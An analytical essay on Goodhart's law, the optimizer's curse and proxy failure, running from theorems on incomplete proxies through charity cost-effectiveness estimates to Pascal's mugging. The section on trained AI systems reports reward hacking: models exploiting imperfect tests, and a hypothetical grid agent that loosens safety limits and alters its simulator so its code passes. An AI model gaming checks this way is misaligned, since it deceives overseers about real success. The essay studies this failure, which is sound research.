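Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and has a machine improve them. More of any feature is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a minimum level. The person gives the machine a proxy that counts only some of the features, perhaps because the rest are hard to measure. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

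One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, maximising it gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly.

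The proof that omitted features end up at their minimum is short:

1. Suppose the machine has settled on a state with the highest possible proxy score, and some omitted feature is still above its minimum.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy does not count it, so the score stays the same, but the reduction frees some resources.
3. Spend those resources on a feature that the proxy does count. The score goes up.
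4. The score was therefore not the highest possible, which contradicts the first step.

This argument requires neither malice nor a mistake about the features that the proxy counts. But it depends heavily on step 2, because reducing the omitted feature has to free resources that the counted features can use. A school that drops music lessons gains hours for test practice, but it may gain nothing by exhausting its teachers, because students do worse on tests when their teachers are tired. Maximising the proxy protects an unmeasured feature that helps to produce the measured one, at least up to a point. The theorem applies best to features that compete for the same time, money or attention.

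### Happiness, beauty and a limited budget

Neth works through a case with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and neither feature can fall below 0. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature requires twice as many resources as the unit before it. The best state within this limit uses 10 units of resources on each feature, which gives about 3.32 of each and a true value of about 6.64.

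The world starts with 3 of each, so its value is 6, and 4 of its 20 units of resources are unspent. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone decides to maximise happiness alone. They might take the following route:

| Step | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut beauty to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
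| Cut beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness rises at every step, so someone who measures only happiness sees steady progress. But true value peaks after the first step and ends well below where it started. Giving up the last two units of beauty adds only a quarter of a unit of happiness.

If the world starts with 2 units of each, its value is 4. The same maximisation ends in the same place, at 4.25, which is a slight improvement this time. Spending the spare resources on happiness and then stopping would have produced a much better result, with 4 units of happiness, 2 of beauty and a value of 6.

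Neth measures the loss in two ways. Compared with the best attainable state, maximising happiness loses about 2.4 units wherever the world starts, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to find the true function and maximise it instead. Compared with leaving things alone, maximising happiness loses 1.75 units from the first starting point and gains 0.25 from the second.

### What has to be true for a proxy to fail

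The fall of the omitted features to their minimum does not by itself show harm, because those features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, going far enough in any direction leads either to infeasible states or to states with utility below that level. They prove that under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

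Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the example with happiness and beauty satisfies it, but the proxy still does some good when the world starts with 2 of each, since beauty cannot fall below 0 and this limits the damage. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale the true values to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The maximiser ends up in the same state as before, which is still worse than 3 of each, but compactness no longer holds. Renumbering the states should not affect the explanation of why the proxy fails.

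He suggests two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance.* In every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance.* Some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state, because it leaves every omitted feature at its minimum. Under Actual Balance, it ends in a state worse than the present one. The example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, but it meets Actual Balance only when it starts from 3 of each, because a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25. Neither condition requires a cardinal scale of value, which is hard to establish, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

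Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps publish slightly less significant papers and still gain overall, but no number of papers would make up for a total lack of significance. The example is convincing, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. We already know that maximising the proxy drives the omitted features to their minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that such a state is worse than the present.

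It is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with a question people can try to answer: is there something we don't measure whose complete loss would leave us worse off than we are today? For a hospital that works reasonably well, the answer is surely yes. For a famine camp whose managers count only the calories they deliver, the answer may be no, because there is little left to lose. Neth defends Actual Balance partly by suggesting that there is usually some reason for the way things are, which is least persuasive where things are terrible. His argument is therefore weaker against charities that measure deaths from malaria than against a ministry that runs a good school system by its test scores.

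### The dilemma for maximisers

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma. Under decision theory, we should maximise a utility function, but somebody has to choose the function. Nobody can write down a broad function that is sensitive to everything that matters, though it might capture our values. A function sensitive to only a few measurable things is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually makes things worse. Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures are often self-defeating in the long run, and gives effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis as examples. He also considers remedies, such as changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, and finds serious problems with all of them.

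The dilemma does not affect utilitarianism as a standard of rightness. Neth needs a true utility function to say that the proxy has failed, and that function could be a utilitarian one. The dilemma's force as an objection to decision procedures depends on how far someone maximises the proxy. Neth's results concern the long run, and he says they do not show how soon the decline begins. A donor who buys bed nets controls a tiny share of the world's resources and cannot reduce anything to its minimum. A regulator who analyses one rule at a time usually cannot either, though thousands of such rules might together. The dilemma is most serious for a government that ties a whole public service to one target, or for a powerful AI system that pursues a fixed goal.

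### When errors in the measure stay harmless

Leaving things out is one way a proxy can differ from the true goal. Other researchers have asked more generally which differences do harm. Some differences are harmless. For example, a questionnaire that adds two points to everybody's score still ranks people correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about the scores used to train AI.

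El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat each option's measured score as its true value plus an error. An option can get a very high score because it is very good or because its error is very large. Which is likelier depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average. Wealth has a thick one, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. For errors unrelated to true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results include these:

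| True value | Error | Effect of choosing ever higher scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | True value keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential (fairly thin tail) | True value rises, then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law (thick tail) | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |

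In the first case, if the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, an option with a very high score has a true value of about 0.8 times that score on average. The top-scoring option is therefore worse than its score suggests, but choosing higher scores still helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the true value keeps rising even as the correlation between score and value fades among the top options.

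Thick-tailed errors are much more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. To pick the top 1 per cent safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995, which few measures in social science approach.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to like whatever the algorithm has shown before. The measure underestimated this effect. Across the candidate algorithms, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the best measured score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. A measure can therefore correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still lead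 to a terrible choice when it is maximised. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example very simplified and do not offer it as evidence about real platforms.

A proxy's error may depend on the true value, so whether the proxy is safe depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how common large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to belong to the worst options. Choosing higher scores then drives the expected true value towards zero, and it falls faster when the error has a *thinner* tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected value to a quarter with one thick-tailed error, and to a sixteenth with a thinner-tailed one.

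Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot say in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, because they cannot write down the true goal and so cannot measure how far the proxy departs from it. Maier and colleagues want a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. They consider it a plausible default that further optimisation will eventually do harm, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves open. This argument makes thick tails in the error plausible but does not measure them. People may also be able to notice a turning point that they could not predict, if they check the results against something better than the proxy.

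### Nearly right values and wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising an almost perfect proxy can still lead to disaster. In one example, an AI system controls the switches at a railway junction with two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. A system that values the first three correctly but gives the crash a value of 1 is right about three-quarters of the settings, yet it will crash the trains. More generally, where outcomes vary continuously, some catastrophic proxy always exists, however small a disagreement the developers allow. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst state.

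The proof shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy in their proof is not particularly natural, and that most natural proxies would probably be well aligned if the developers' test was strict. Their model does not cover which value functions training tends to produce, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The result on trade-offs is more relevant to ordinary policy. It applies when the proxy includes every feature that people care about but may weight them wrongly. Suppose the proxy for a system that runs a restaurant includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The system is efficient, in that it could not improve one without reducing the other, but it might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

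How much a wrong weight matters depends on how much of one good must be given up to gain more of another. In Neth's example, suppose the planner includes beauty but gives happiness three times its proper weight, maximising 3x + y. The result is about 3.9 units of happiness and 2.3 of beauty, with a true value of 6.23, which is above the starting value of 6 and not far below the maximum of 6.64. The outcome is worse than the start only if happiness gets more than four times its proper weight. A rough guess at the importance of beauty is much better than leaving it out here, because extreme mixtures sacrifice a lot of one good for a little more of the other. Where that sacrifice is smaller, a wrong weight can do far more damage. A health authority that cannot measure kindness well might still do better with a crude score for it than with none, though its staff could learn to game that score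 too.

### How much information a safe objective would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer's true objective gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, but the agent maximises a fixed proxy for that objective. The agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

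Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. One acts without any information about its environment or about what people want, like a robot running on an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary objective. On their account, its competence makes it dangerous, because it might rearrange the world beyond recognition and destroy almost everything people value. They are concerned with settings where the first agent does much better than the second, and they define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the two agents' results.

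One example is an agent that writes software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards it for keeping outages low and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after learning of them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

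The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true objective:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to say which outcomes are safe before knowing which ones will be possible. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer needs to list about a million safe ones. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which no designer could supply.

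That conclusion depends heavily on *D*. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01. Then *D* is roughly 2.3 bits, and with *p* at one in a million the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The minimum reaches terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes nearly as much information as describing it completely. This may be true, since most ways of arranging the world's matter would be worthless to us, but the paper does not establish it. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be higher even in the 290-kilobyte example.

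The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People who know that a blackout is bad on Monday don't have to learn that it is also bad on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second version, which groups similar outcomes and gives every outcome in a group the same value. They argue that the minimum would still be very large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the groups remain unrelated, so an agent that learned that blackouts are bad would still know nothing about the value of floods. The most important question about the result is probably how well AI systems generalise between such cases, which Marklund and colleagues mostly leave to future work.

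Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy may contain, some proxy and some level of optimisation do better than an agent that knows nothing. Under mild optimisation, the agent stays close to the harmless policies it would have followed anyway and shifts only slightly towards those the proxy favours. The same thing happened in Neth's example, where the first gains in happiness did not reduce beauty. But the theorem doesn't establish how much optimisation is right, and limiting an agent's capability also limits the good it can do. They recommend looking for ways to update the proxy as the agent works, since their main result applies only to a fixed objective.

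### Evidence from trained AI systems

AI developers have to use proxies because they can't ask a person to judge every answer during training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Chatbots can get these scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens, including padding answers and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

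In the best-known early experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, to avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate it, and then optimised a chatbot's answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. The true score peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β). Larger proxies did better. The researchers estimated α and β by fitting the formula to the large model's scores after those scores had already shown the decline.

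Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial gaming because they thought their models were too weak for it, but they warned that stronger models might behave differently. Later models have gamed their measures. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model trained on an imperfect automatic test, while a stricter test that did not affect the training measured its real success. The share of its solutions that passed the imperfect test rose to 86 per cent, while the share that passed the strict test peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. By the end, about 65 per cent of its solutions exploited the imperfect test.

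The model's written reasoning also changed. When the researchers gave it a fixed set of cheating solutions, it defended them as correct in 82 per cent of cases at step 40, but in only 14 per cent at step 200. Over the same period, the share of cases in which it described the output as wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model's behaviour, but here it distinguished between doing the task and passing the test, a distinction that adversarial gaming requires.

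Developers also run into proxy failure without looking for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an AI agent to search for information and answer questions. The reward gave it points for searching a lot, citing sources plausibly and using the right format, all of which it could do without getting the answer right. The reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the maximum length did not help, so the developers blamed the structure of the reward. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the machine neglects one thing that people want because it can score more easily on others.

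Nobody yet knows how common such failures are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6 per cent of the time, while a version trained further with reinforcement learning did so 13.9 per cent of the time. This suggests optimisation made the problem worse, but it is one comparison within one family of models. The survey also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate, since padding an answer is very different from tampering with a test. Maximising an imperfect proxy does not always affect the true score in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work on when the true score keeps improving, when it falls from the start and when it falls first and then recovers.

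These experiments are good evidence that proxy failure happens at levels of optimisation that developers already use. They are much weaker evidence that such failure would be catastrophic, and Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. The researchers could detect the decline because they had a better measure that they kept out of the training. A health authority has only other proxies to check against. It could send independent interviewers to a random sample of patients and make sure that no clinic's budget depends on the results.

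## Why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint

Even if a health authority had the right objective and its clinics never gamed their figures, it would still have to choose between programmes using estimates, some too high and some too low. The programme with the highest estimate will usually do worse than predicted, even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause this shortfall.

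In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates the value of each and picks the option with the highest estimate. The errors in the estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

To see why, suppose more simply that each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances. The best-looking of the three options is overrated unless all three estimates are too low, which has a probability of one in eight. The winner's average estimate is therefore 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one favours estimates that are too high.

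### More options and noisier estimates

Every extra option is another chance for a large error in the flattering direction. If all the options are truly equal and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's average overestimate grows like this:

| Options compared | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

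The figure for 30 options matches the "around twice" that Luke Muehlhauser quotes from a textbook in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The disappointment is also proportional to the error, so it is ten times as large if estimates of lives saved are typically off by 500 rather than 50.

Real options usually differ in true value, which reduces the expected disappointment. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own paper, in which a simulation mistake had produced disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05.

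The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a similar result with two colleagues in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the analyst may still have made the right choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The over-optimism matters mainly for budgets and for deciding whether even the best option is worth its cost.

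Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied half of the programmes and 200 for the speculative half. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually worse than the well-studied programme with the highest estimate. An evaluator who ignored the speculative half would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

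### Correcting for the noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such an option before estimating its value. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = s² / (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values of options of this kind, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose the prior mean is 1 and *s* is 1.

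| | Estimate | Error (*e*) | α | Adjusted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 5 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| Option B | 10 | 3 | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

Option A is the better choice even though B's estimate is twice as high. B's estimate is so rough that it should hardly change what we expect from such an option.

The adjusted figure is the average true value of all the options that would have produced that estimate. Choosing the highest adjusted figure therefore creates no new bias if the prior and the error size are right. In titotal's simulation, the correction raised the share of correct choices between the best speculative programme and the best well-studied one from about 30 to 75 per cent. The discount depends on the ratio of *e* to *s*, so a noisy field does not always need a heavy one. If estimates for medical research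 projects have twice the error of those for clinics, but the projects' true effects also vary twice as much, α is the same for both.

The estimate was 1,400 points for the health authority's pain clinic and 1,080 for its depression service. Suppose similar programmes have gained 1,000 points on average, with a standard deviation of 200. The pain treatment is new, so the standard error of its estimate might be 400, compared with 100 for the established depression therapy. Adjusting both estimates towards the average gives 1,080 for the clinic and 1,064 for the depression service. The clinic's lead falls from 320 points to 16, and slightly more doubt about the new treatment would reverse it.

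### Charity estimates and the missing prior

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, used this reasoning against donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give wherever the result is highest. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), he imagines a passer-by who can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If she guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, and takes that estimate literally, she would conclude that she should walk on and donate the money.

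His clearest example compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average beer's score, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does. It isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, showed how much depends on the prior. Suppose a programme appears to save a life for $100, and that this puts it at the edge of the top 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor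 of 10,000, the typical programme saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260. A donor with the first prior should be far more suspicious of the $100 estimate.

Karnofsky thought his gut feeling drew on more information than any prior he could write down, so he preferred to state it openly as an intuition and let others challenge it. He admitted that people can use their gut as an excuse to believe what they like. But he objected to donors who simply cut an estimate to 10 or 20 per cent of its value, because the right discount depends on *s* and *e* and might be far larger.

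Toby Ord replied that this was an argument against calculating expected value from raw figures, not against maximising it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the objection went a bit further. He wrote that expected value may be the correct goal, but that it is so hard to calculate properly that heuristics and intuition are often more reliable. Ord could accept this without changing his view of what makes an act right, because it is a claim about how to make decisions.

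Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, doubted that the correction was available at all. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argued that it suits organisations with long records of predicted and actual results. Few charities have measured their impact rigorously, and many causes are too new to have a record. Filling the gap with a hunch makes ordinary judgment look like a mathematical method. When Smith tried to guess the chance that someone will build a working emulation of a human brain in his lifetime, he went from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then settled on one in 1,000 as a compromise.

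Smith is right that such a number can't support a fine ranking. But leaving an estimate unadjusted also relies on an assumption, because it sets α at 1. That is correct only if the estimate has no error or the true values vary without limit, and both are less believable than a rough prior. Smith also advises against taking the figures literally, and would rather check whether an option looks good under several different models, ask experts, and fund work whose results donors can observe. These are sensible ways to reduce the error, but they don't remove the curse because, as titotal points out, someone who ranks charities by gut feeling is still choosing the highest of many uncertain assessments.

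### How GiveWell adjusts its figures

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse. He proposed that it simulate the uncertainty in each estimate and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined, and its researcher Adam Salisbury explains why in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*.

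GiveWell already marks down the inputs to its cost-effectiveness estimates. Follow-ups to a single trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10 per cent. GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of that effect, an increase of about 1.3 per cent, because the result seemed implausibly large and nobody had replicated it. It counts 74 per cent of the effect that trials found for vitamin A supplements, and makes little or no adjustment to the evidence for preventive malaria medicine. Salisbury argues that using the 20th percentile as well would penalise uncertain programmes twice. He also finds it easier to judge the plausibility of an effect on income than that of a final cost-effectiveness figure.

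This defence works if the marked-down inputs are GiveWell's best guesses after allowing for everything it knows. GiveWell should then treat two such guesses equally, even if one is much less certain. titotal suspects that GiveWell examines each programme in isolation and does not allow enough for having picked the programmes with the highest estimates from a large number. The complaint is fair if the discounts are too small, but, as GiveWell concedes, nobody can check the 13 per cent figure because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income.

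GiveWell also concedes that it sometimes used noisy data without adjusting them. Its model of bed nets deducted 59 per cent for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, mostly because test results vary widely. Another model implied that a rotavirus vaccine could prevent only 2 per cent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36 per cent in a Nigerian state, although an Indian trial had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54 per cent. Adjusting inputs can't help if the model leaves out something important, so GiveWell also considers expert opinion and a charity's track record. It has started to give ranges for its main figures. In one draft estimate, bed nets in Uganda were 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27.

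In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. The first two are in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), and *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes several more.

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash incentives for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
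| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people using them | About a third as many users as expected |
| Bed nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Original cost-effectiveness estimate | About the same |

The vaccination programme cost about $20 per child instead of $40. The vitamin A programme did worse because fewer children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. A separate study in Kenya raised doubts about the charity's monitoring of the chlorine dispensers, and independent surveys then found much lower use. GiveWell did not renew funding for the dispensers.

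For the first two grants together, GiveWell now estimates 8,350 deaths averted, compared with the 6,500 it predicted. This is little evidence against the curse, because two grants are too few to establish an average and GiveWell did not choose them at random. The later figures are also estimates, and less than two weeks after publishing the first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error that had made it greatly underestimate the deaths its vaccination funding would avert. The lookbacks do show how large the errors can be. Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind them, said in GiveWell's June 2026 webinar that staff are tempted to reject a programme that scores 8 when the bar is 10, as if the 8 were precise. The vaccination grant had scored close to the bar, and in hindsight rejecting it would have been a mistake. GiveWell can look back only on grants it made, so this method won't reveal good programmes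 that it underestimated and turned down.

Another check is to compare different evaluators' estimates. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, found in 2025 that its estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. This agreement is reassuring about arithmetic and judgment, but less so about errors in the trials and disease statistics, because both funders use the same ones.

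### Forecasts and results in public works

Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) compares forecasts with results for 2,062 public investment projects, including roads, railways and dams. Costs were usually higher than forecast and benefits lower, and the forecasts typically overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project. Suppose a railway's benefits are forecast to be twice its costs. If that ratio is overstated by 50 per cent, the true ratio is about 1.3. If it is overstated by 200 per cent, the true ratio is about 0.7, and the railway's costs exceed its benefits.

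The sample is not random, because Flyvbjerg and Bester could use only projects with good enough records. They suspect that well-managed projects keep better records, in which case the true errors are even larger.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, objected in 2018 to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. They argued that early budgets are a poor baseline because a project often changes a great deal between the first decision and the building contract. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the contract. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the early budget is the figure politicians had when they approved the project. That makes it the better baseline for judging cost-benefit analysis as a way to choose projects, although some of the extra cost may have paid for a better project.

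Researchers also disagree about the cause. Flyvbjerg and Bester explain the errors mainly by psychological bias, especially optimism. The transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau had pointed out in 2013 that unbiased forecasts could produce the same pattern. Governments build the projects that look best, so they tend to build those whose costs the planners underestimated. Proposals with overestimated costs go unbuilt and never enter the data. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is hard to distinguish from optimism in a sample of completed projects. I expect both play a part, but they call for different remedies.

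 Independent audits can restrain optimistic planners, but they do nothing about selection.

Planners can correct for both by looking up how far similar past projects missed their forecasts and adjusting the new forecast by that amount. Flyvbjerg calls this method reference class forecasting, and the British Treasury has told departments to make such adjustments since 2003. The method is similar to Smith and Winkler's correction but simpler. Road builders have the records it requires, which Chris Smith found missing in philanthropy.

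### Tiny chances of enormous value

Nobody has such records for the most extreme bets. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed benefit if the outcome is good enough. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be must accept this view.

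In practice, the probability is the first difficulty. Suppose a project might save a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future lives. If its chance of success is one in 10 billion, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and if the chance is one in 10 trillion, it saves 100. An analyst has no experience to help her judge which is closer. If she gives each guess equal weight, she gets about 50,000 lives, almost all of which comes from the more hopeful guess. If she compares a hundred such projects, the one with the highest estimate will probably be one whose chances she has badly overestimated. Some small probabilities can be estimated more reliably. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and surveys of the sky.

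Karnofsky thought that the Bayesian correction answers Pascal's mugging. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X with a standard error of X, then the weight on the claim, α, is 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001, so larger claims deserve less weight.

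This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a big enough claim would still come out ahead. The second is that the true values follow a bell curve, which makes enormous effects practically impossible from the start. Ord objected that neither this curve nor its logarithmic version is right for such cases. If an effect ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, bigger claims count for less, but if it is only five times less likely, they count for more. Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about strangers with magic powers but much less decisive about research that might prevent a catastrophe, where very large effects are rare but not absurd.

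Someone could instead refuse these bets on principle, by ignoring any probability below some threshold, say one in 100,000. Whether a risk falls below the threshold then depends on how one describes it. Suppose a chemical in the water gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A regulator who applies the threshold to each person separately would ignore the chemical, though about 300 people would die.

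Another way is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that saving *n* million lives has a value of 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1), which can never reach 100. Saving one life has a value of about 0.0001, so no promised outcome can be worth more than about a million times as much, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth at most about a millionth of saving one life. But saving 100 million people has a value of 99.01, and saving all 8 billion people alive has a value of only 99.99. A 99 per cent chance of saving everyone is therefore worth 98.99, which is less than the value of saving 100 million for certain.

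A higher ceiling only moves the problem to larger numbers, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. A 99 per cent chance of saving vastly more than a million lives seems better than saving a million for certain, and 99 per cent of that chance of saving vastly more again seems better still. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 540 million. Anyone who accepts every step, and that "better than" is transitive, must prefer this long shot to the certain million. Rejecting a step means holding that, at some point, no prize is large enough to make up for a 1 per cent cut in the chance of winning it.

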